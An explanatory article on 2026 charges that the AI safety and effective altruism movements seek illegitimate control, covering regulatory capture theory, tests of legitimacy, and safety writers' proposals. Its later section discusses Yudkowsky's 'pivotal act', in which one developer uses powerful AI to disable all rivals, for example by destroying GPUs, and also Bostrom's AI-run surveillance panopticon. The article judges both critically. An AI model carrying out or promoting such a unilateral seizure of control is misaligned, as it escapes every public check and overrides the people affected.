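# Charges that the AI safety movement is itself seeking illegitimate control

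## What the AI safety movement is accused of, and by whom

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, advocacy groups and company staff who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They often disagree with one another. Several kinds of critics accuse them of seeking illegitimate power over regulators, companies and, in the broadest version of the charge, the future of humanity. In September 2026 the accusation became a theme of US government messaging.

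On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump responded that Monday with six social media posts. He called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and described opponents of the technology as traitors, according to *I am the hoax buster* (RTL Today, 2026). Early that week, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective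 altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and placed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at the movement's foundation. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

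### The camps

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Much of the money has gone to global health. Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, a reply on the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, says donors who follow the charity evaluator GiveWell have given $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. AI became a major cause later, especially among "longtermists", who give great weight to protecting future generations. EA and the AI safety movement only partly overlap,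 since many effective altruists work on causes such as malaria and many safety researchers have never had anything to do with EA. US officials tend to treat the two as one, which is how shrimp welfare enters the White House memo's argument about AI policy.

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The safety movement warns about these companies but also helped to build them. Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism (EA) and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and many effective altruists took jobs at the labs. Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, but notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. An accusation against "the movement"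 can therefore be aimed at people who run a lab, people who want to stop one, or both.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and see most safety regulation as harmful. Their best-known text is probably the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) counts Trump among them from the start. The accuser who appears most often is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

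AI ethics critics are scholars and campaigners who focus on corporate power and on present harms such as biased systems and surveillance. They distrust warnings about human extinction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the ambition to build superhuman AI and the fear of it come from the same family of ideologies. Accelerationists and ethics critics dislike each other, but their complaints about the safety movement overlap a good deal.

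### The five charges

One charge is that safety rules are written to protect incumbents. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation is written or enforced to serve a private interest at the public's expense. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic in a post of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Others on the right have joined in. *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged Republicans to be wary of large AI companies that come to Washington for help.

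The charge of regulatory capture differs from the complaint that regulation slows companies down, because capture requires that somebody gains. Sacks has also made the second complaint, saying that a regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI", would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) reported the remark, and its writer replied that he was posing a false choice. Sacks may be right about the queues, but a rule can slow every company without favouring any of them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, by Palazzolo and Efrati, is more relevant to capture because it reports that the two companies lobbied to have federal requirements apply to lagging competitors too. However, the rivals it names are Meta and SpaceXAI, which are hardly the start-ups Sacks says he is defending. Trump has asked why AI firms want regulation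 that will drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he and Sacks mean the same rule, this contradicts Sacks's charge that the firms would benefit from it.

Some critics accuse **a network of organisations with common funders** of steering government from within, through staff, advisers and friendly research groups. Sacks calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and includes former Biden officials in it. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign around Moskovitz, a billionaire who backs Coefficient Giving. Crozier (2026) made a similar case about organisations that present themselves as independent, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In a student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*,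 Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by political action committees, philanthropies and non-profits to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

Shared funding is fairly easy to document. Claiming that the funder tells the recipients what to say goes further, and claiming that officials then act on the funder's wishes rather than their superiors' goes further still. The word "premeditated" adds little, since political campaigns are always deliberate.

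**The boardroom.** Critics charge that safety advocates use seats on company boards to take over firms they neither built nor bought. The charge dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' misapplied effective altruism. The charge rests almost entirely on that episode, so the facts of the case matter more here than for the other charges.

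Critics accuse AI companies of forming a cartel and dictating to governments, in both cases replacing public law with private arrangements. In September 2026 Sacks told the labs to slow down if they wished, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also spoke of cartel-like policy, in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Within a week of the companies' announcements, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

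Other accusations come from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. In February 2026 Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", in a post that the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reproduced. Common Dreams quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling those terms "defective altruism".

The broadest charge is that the movement's beliefs license a small group to decide humanity's future. Critics argue that if extinction is at stake, almost any concentration of power can look justified to the people who expect to hold it. Sacks made a version of this charge when he said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued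 that wide access to AI is a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, contends that Silicon Valley's elite took up EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

In a March 2026 podcast, Sacks criticised Anthropic for wanting companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, but he allowed that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to freeze out competitors, MRC Free Speech America reported. A sincere believer can still write a rule that happens to enrich an incumbent. Evidence of sincerity therefore does less to rebut the capture charge than the movement's members sometimes suppose, and their critics overestimate how well evidence of profit proves bad faith.

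### Same charges, opposite remedies

The critics agree far more about what is wrong than about what to do. On the cartel charge, Sacks wants no antitrust waiver and no approval process, because he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but their proposal is far from what Sacks wants. They set out how to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

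Critics who make the ideology charge are split in the same way. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that the United States had ignored aviation engineers and paid hobbyists to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. Greenwood objects that the wrong people dominate the field, and proposes the slow, boring, expert regulation that drones in fact received. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, treats "AI doomerism", which Trump objects to, as the least of EA's excesses. The number of accusers is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a charge, since critics who think the labs exaggerate the danger to win regulation do not corroborate those who think the labs exaggerate it to avoid regulation.

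### When control is illegitimate

Seeking influence is not in itself illegitimate. Citizens, companies and charities in a democracy may petition officials, fund research and try to place like-minded people in public jobs, and everyone in this dispute does some of it. Altman has talked to the White House about tools for slowing development. The memo against EA, whose author Curi and Caputo do not name, was an outsider's attempt to steer the government. Even the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit say they object to a private agreement, not to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

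Control is illegitimate when people gain or use power over others without a right that those others have reason to accept. This definition is vague, but three tests make it easier to apply.

- Authority: did existing rules grant the power used?
- Openness: were the act and its reasons public?
- Answerability: can those affected contest or undo it?

The authority test comes from the idea of procedural legitimacy, which holds that a decision's legitimacy depends on how people reached it, not on its merits. For example, the loser of a fair election has to accept the winner even if the winner is a poor choice. Immanuel Kant made an earlier case for openness in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public.

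The idea of answerability owes most to the philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as another person's capacity to interfere in one's choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. On this account, power becomes legitimate through a check that the people subject to it can actually use, not through good intentions.

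Suppose the board of a food charity dismisses its director. The bylaws let a majority of trustees do so, and a majority votes for it, so the board acts lawfully and within its authority. It tells staff and donors only that it has lost confidence in the director. That is not very open, though there may be decent reasons for it, such as sparing the director a public row. How answerable the board is depends on how trustees are chosen. If members elect them, members can vote them out. If trustees choose their own successors, the staff and the people the charity feeds have no vote. The board is then only loosely answerable, through indirect means: donors can stop giving, the director can sue over the contract, and in the United States a state attorney general can act against trustees who abuse their position. These judgments don't depend on whether the next director feeds more people. If the chair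 had changed the locks without a vote, the chair would have acted without authority even if everyone agreed that the director was hopeless.

The tests cannot simply be added up, because failing on authority is usually enough to condemn an act, while secrecy alone is not. A jury deliberates in private, but the law gives it the power to decide and a higher court can often correct it. The authority test is weak where no law applies, since almost anything passes. A company that trains a very powerful and possibly dangerous model may break no rule, yet most of the people who would bear the consequences have no way to object. Pettit's worry applies to that company at least as much as to an advocate who wants to stop it. The tests must therefore be applied to accelerationists and government officials as well as to the safety movement.

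### Charges and labels

A charge is worth investigating if some finding would count against it. All five meet that standard, the ideology charge least comfortably.

| Charge | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Capture | The rules that labs asked for cost them more than they cost smaller rivals |
| The network | Staff with outside funding disclosed it and took direction from the officials they served |
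| The boardroom | Directors acted within their powers, for reasons unconnected with the movement's aims |
| The cartel, and dictating to governments | Each lab slowed down by its own decision or under public law; the contract terms were ones a supplier may ordinarily set |
| The ideology | The movement's writings consistently leave the large decisions to public institutions |

The labels "cult" and "doomer" contain no specific factual claim to check. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) records accusations of cult-like behaviour, which a critic could turn into a charge by alleging, say, that members who dissent lose their jobs. According to a February 2026 Fortune headline, the Pentagon branded Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". Only "liar" can be checked against his statements. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm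 was a "psyop" tied to election season. This includes a factual claim, that someone coordinated the alarm, which messages or payments could confirm.

The movement's defenders also appeal to popularity. The reply on Singer's newsletter contrasts Trump's poor approval ratings with majority support for EA among people familiar with its tenets, but neither figure bears on whether the network charge is true.

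## What the theory of regulatory capture predicts

The charge that safety rules protect incumbents has academic roots. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that serious discussions of capture nearly always start from this article, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

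### How an industry acquires a rule

Stigler began with the government's power to force people to do things, which no company has alone. An industry might use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler thought industries mostly avoid asking for cash, because new firms would enter to share it. His example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have served the industry just as well.

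Each voter had little reason to fight this. Five billion dollars among some 200 million Americans came to about $25 each, and few people will study import law to save $25. The refiners had a fortune at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones. Politicians need votes and resources, and an organised industry can supply both. A legislator who refused favours to ten industries would make ten determined enemies, while the public's mild annoyance at each favour would not add up to a winning coalition.

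Some of the results are hard to explain without regulatory capture. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for the difference.

Later writers added the regulator's dependence on industry expertise to Stigler's theory. An agency that oversees a complicated technology has to learn much of what it knows from the companies that make it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies both ideas to AI and concludes that the big technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. However, dependence can produce industry-friendly decisions without capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter 2014) describes work by the political scientist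 Nolan McCarty on regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest but need specialised information from business. Their decisions may seem to favour industry and still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

Stigler's theory also gives big companies less influence over regulation than people who cite it tend to assume. Small firms have political influence beyond their market share. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Organised opponents can also block a rule. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, presumably because farmers objected to paying more, though Stigler admitted that his licensing statistics were not robust. Start-ups and their investors are organised opponents of AI regulation with allies in the White House, so the theory does not predict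 that the largest labs will simply get their way.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman drew a milder conclusion than Stigler's. A safety rule can be worth having and still favor large companies. Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, for example, may be good for patients, but large drug companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. Peltzman made the same point about the US banking reforms of 2010, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

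### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates its theory with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because people buy from bootleggers when legal sellers are closed. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moved money from one group to another. The Baptists can be right about alcohol and unaware of what the bootleggers are doing. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in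 Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "crude".

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and as the bootleggers AI executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" sheltered from start-ups and open-source competitors. He wanted companies to build as fast as they could but not be allowed to capture the regulator. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman also said he opposed regulatory capture, while recommending that the government license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Andreessen's worry was reasonable, because licences are the kind of entry control Stigler had in mind.

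Andreessen's essay is weaker on who counts as a bootlegger. It suggests that people who receive a salary or grants for warning about AI probably do. By that standard, almost every professional campaigner is a bootlegger, and so is a venture capitalist who argues against regulating the AI start-ups their firm invests in. Yandle's scheme fits opponents of AI regulation equally well. Libertarians who oppose the rules on principle can supply the moral argument, and investors who would profit from having no rules can supply the money.

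### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars had become far too quick to diagnose capture. They define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. To show it, an accuser needs to:

- give an account of the public interest that others could prove mistaken;
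- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the special interest;
- show that the interested group intended the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Motive alone does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder in which witnesses had heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railway regulator, because he expected the regulator to come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

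A company's support for a rule is weaker evidence of capture than Olney's letter. A frontier lab that endorses a bill requiring safety tests may want to burden its rivals, but it may also expect a harsher bill if this one fails, or its managers may think the tests are a good idea. The endorsement does not establish what the public interest is, whether the bill departs from it, or whether the lab had any effect on the text. Moss and Carpenter recount that in 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing broadcasters, who did stand to gain, but historical research found essentially no evidence of capture.

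Game theory also gives reason for caution about judging a rule by a lab's support, which is consistent with both good and bad rules. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses a game between a company that builds a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this game, some well-designed rules raise safety and leave both companies better off, so a company could support one out of self-interest without harming anyone. Badly designed minimum standards lower overall safety, because the first company can do less and rely on the second company's legal duties.

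The public interest is the hardest part of the standard to define. Engstrom (2013) points out that every capture claim depends on a difficult judgment about what policy would have served the public. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes that legislators wrote into statutes as a guide. This works better for an old agency than for AI, where people are still arguing about what the statute should be.

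Carpenter and Moss also allow that groups other than the regulated industry can capture regulation, such as activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does. On this view, the AI safety movement could capture a regulator even if no company profited from it. An accuser would have to show that the rule gives more weight to preventing catastrophe than the public would want on reflection, and that the movement's efforts caused this. Few of the movement's critics have tried to show the first part.

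Even proven capture may not justify repealing a rule. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's test, capture is weak if the rule's benefits to society still exceed its ordinary costs plus the loss that capture adds. It is strong if that loss turns a net benefit into a net harm. A weakly captured rule needs repair, but the public would be worse off without it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most real cases are weak.

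### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs every AI company, whatever its size, $5 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |

Without an exemption, the smallest company spends 400 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the largest does. A cost of 10% of revenue could easily wipe out its profit. Peltzman described this fixed-cost effect, which does not require a conspiracy.

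But the large company does not automatically gain, because it pays the $5 million too. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales to break even. That is half of one small company's revenue, but only 5% of the combined revenue of ten such companies. If the large company already runs the tests voluntarily, the rule costs it nothing extra, and it comes out ahead with any new business it wins.

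With the exemption, the $50 million company pays nothing and the $20 billion company pays 0.025% of its revenue, so the smaller company now has a very small advantage. But an exemption for start-ups can leave mid-sized challengers at a disadvantage. The $500 million company fares worst, because it pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the $20 billion company does and competes with rivals just below the threshold that pay nothing.

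The type of threshold matters as well. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any fixed threshold based on the model will come to cover smaller companies as the frontier advances, including some that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models. But a revenue threshold would exempt a new lab with billions from investors and no sales yet, however dangerous its models.

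### Predictions to check against real bills

If incumbents are using safety law as a barrier to competitors, there should be evidence of it in the text of the bills and in who pushed for which wording. Companies can also make regulation weaker than the public interest requires, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", and this should leave different evidence.

| What to look at | Incumbents building a barrier | Companies weakening the rule |
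|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Small developers must comply along with large ones | High thresholds and wide exemptions leave few companies covered |
| Permission to operate | Developers need a licence or approval | Developers certify themselves |
| Content | Fixed costs, or practices the largest labs already follow | Few duties that would change what any lab does |
| Positions | The largest labs in favour, smaller rivals against | Large and small companies against |
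| Amendments the labs win | Less relief for small firms | Lower penalties, fewer audits, less liability |

If the largest labs oppose a bill that exempts small developers, that would be strong evidence against the barrier theory for that bill. If a lab drops its opposition only after legislators cut the penalties, corrosive capture becomes more plausible, though legislators may have had good reasons for the cuts. Drafts and private lobbying are more informative than press releases about the final text.

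The behaviour of safety groups is most informative where their interests differ from the incumbents'. Someone who fears catastrophe from the most powerful models has little reason to want paperwork for a $50 million company that trains nothing dangerous, but an incumbent might. If safety groups themselves ask for such companies to be exempt, that is evidence against their being fronts for the big labs. The test is imperfect, because a small company could build or release a dangerous model, and a sincere campaigner might then want the rules to cover it.

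### What experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how capture might happen. The interviews, one of them with a group, took place in January and February 2024, before most of the current fights over AI legislation. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States, with a few from Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

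Most of them worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, a reason that is now out of date. The other made a better argument, that barriers to entry don't apply when training runs cost a billion dollars. The $5 million rule in the example would add half a percent to that cost, so it would hardly affect who reaches the frontier. It could still hurt companies that build smaller models.

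Experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies shape which problems officials think about, for instance by warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by offering their own voluntary safety policies as the template for law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the funding of academic research in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did the prestige of technical experts and executives.

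The interviewees also gave several reasons a company might support regulation, including sincere concern for public safety and a wish for stable rules. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new expense while forcing competitors to meet the same standard. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy.

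This is evidence of what informed people outside the companies believed in early 2024, not of how often capture occurs, and the researchers found some of these people through their own contacts. Andreessen's version of the danger was a minority concern among these experts. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some capture accusations, especially those that served the interests of the corporate figures making them, and cited Andreessen as one example.

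### Are safety rules especially easy to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that the danger deserves more attention than it has had. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the paper, attributes this potential to technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms. Captured rules could entrench those firms and harm smaller developers and the public. Metcalf also points out that safety regulation is popular. On Yandle's account, that popularity is a risk, because greater public concern about a problem gives better cover to someone who wants to profit from the solution.

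These reasons make sense, but they also suggest that capture could favour no regulation. A few large firms can organise against a rule as easily as for one. Officials who depend on the labs for information may believe their claims that a test is impossible or a danger is remote. When the stakes are high, firms have good reason to lobby hard against a costly duty. Companies can also agree more easily to oppose a rule than to support one, since lower costs help all of them while a barrier to entry helps some at the expense of others. Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common across US industry than pressure to expand it.

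AI ethics critics have developed this side of the argument. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases to steer regulators' attention, and privacy technologies to place their data operations outside existing law. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. These critics share Metcalf's suspicion of industry-approved safety measures, but they fear that such measures will replace binding rules.

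Metcalf's warning still holds in a narrower form. Once companies expect regulation to pass anyway, the largest have reason to stop fighting it and start shaping it, and complexity helps them do so. Dickinson proposes avoiding AI-specific law and relying on courts to apply general rules about fraud, harm and contract. That would deny incumbents a new statute to capture, but it would also satisfy companies that want no new duties. Wei and colleagues instead recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside industry. When philanthropists worried about AI catastrophe provide that funding, their critics call the result a network.

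## What AI safety writers have said about taking control

Critics who make the ideology charge say that AI safety writers think they are entitled to decide for everyone else, which would make a network of funders and staff who share that belief more worrying. Anyone can check what these writers believe against two decades of their public arguments. The passages that look worst come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was warning about superhuman AI long before most researchers took it seriously. Bostrom, a philosopher, ran Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

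### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single decisive step that whoever first has very powerful AI would take to stop anyone else from causing catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that somebody would have to perform one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can.) Because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expected that two years after one developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. If the leading developers all held back, they would only buy time. If a careful developer built a weak, harmless system, a careless one could still destroy the world six months later. The careful developer would therefore have to use its AI, while it had few or no rivals, to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.

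Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs" by sending out microscopic machines to find them. He wrote that he did not advocate this, and that he meant it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He added that if burning the GPUs had been exactly enough, it would have been the right answer and he could not have disowned it. He also wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was politically unthinkable, and that he had picked an example he could deny supporting. He therefore recommended a pivotal act without saying which one he would prefer.

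The power to carry out a pivotal act would belong to whichever developer first built an AI capable of one. A private company that used this power would fail all three tests of legitimacy, since no law would authorise the act, the company would probably have to plan it in secret, and nobody could reverse the result. Yudkowsky justifies such an act on the grounds that everyone will otherwise die. He wrote that he would accept an AI capable of a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That position makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain of extinction, and most of the people the act would put at risk don't share that certainty.

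Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with him that year in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). Critch accepted that no weak and safe AI could carry out a pivotal act, but concluded that no single institution should plan one. He argued that if a lab is known to intend a pivotal act, its rivals will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake and will race to act first. The lab also has to hire people who are willing to break property laws and violate national borders, so its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might sneak the AI out on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch was thankful that no successful lab was planning a pivotal act on its own.

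He proposed a "pivotal process" instead, in which many states and companies each carry out part of a change. In his example, they would secure the internet and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the devices, and what violence it would use on countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another reader asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

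Yudkowsky had a point, because monitoring every computer is no less intrusive when governments share the work. But Critch's version is still easier to defend than a pivotal act, which nobody can refuse. Under his version, a government can refuse to install the devices on its own territory unless other governments force it to.

### Bostrom on world government and surveillance

In his 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship and a dominant AI would all qualify. The term therefore doesn't imply approval, although Bostrom did think a singleton could solve problems, such as arms races, that rival states cannot.

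Bostrom (2019) went further in discussing surveillance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make out of glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Deterrence would then fail, and governments would have to catch every attacker in advance.

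To illustrate what this might take, he described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a constant feed to AI systems. If the AI detected suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" would review the feed and could send police or a drone. He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

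Bostrom was exploring this idea and said he offered no judgment on whether the arguments for it outweighed those against. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that showing the hypothesis to be true was not one of his primary purposes. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to switch on. As a safeguard, he suggested that the system should need the permission of several independent parties to operate. He thought it might be prudent in practice to start with narrower measures, such as screening the staff of certain biology labs.

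Bostrom concluded that his vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance generally, and that a higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection. He thought governments might need to put these measures in place before any particular threat was visible, because the warning could be as short as a few hours. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, complained that critics often misread Bostrom, and said he claimed only that mass surveillance would be necessary if one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions. That reading is too generous because it leaves out his broader conclusions.

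Bostrom wrote that the world could have the capacity to stabilise itself even if it could not do so by fully legitimate means alone. For the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough in theory if one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. If a single attack could kill billions, he would consider a state that refused surveillance because it valued personal freedom too highly a "delinquent member of the international community". These statements are conditional, and governments would hold the power rather than AI companies or philosophers, but critics could find them alarming even when they are reported accurately.

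Other people in the movement found the argument weak. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another EA Forum post, objected that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people.

### An enforced halt

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to agree to an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He recommended that states track AI chips and be prepared to bomb a data centre in a country that defied the agreement, even if this risked nuclear war.

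Under this plan, states would hold the power and every AI company would lose some. Governments can debate a treaty in public, amend it and withdraw from it, so Yudkowsky's halt is much more open and accountable than a pivotal act. It is least accountable to a country that never signed and gets bombed anyway. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defence of the movement's ideas, Brennan replies that policymakers have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. That comparison helps Yudkowsky only if the danger from AI is great enough. One reader who replied to his article put the risk of ruin at about 1% and objected to restrictive AI regimes.

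### Ngo's argument that the movement seeks power

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, made a broader criticism in 2024. He argued that the AI safety movement is structurally power-seeking, by which he meant that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motive. His examples were:

- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence in governments and companies
- trying to control how people shape the values of AI systems
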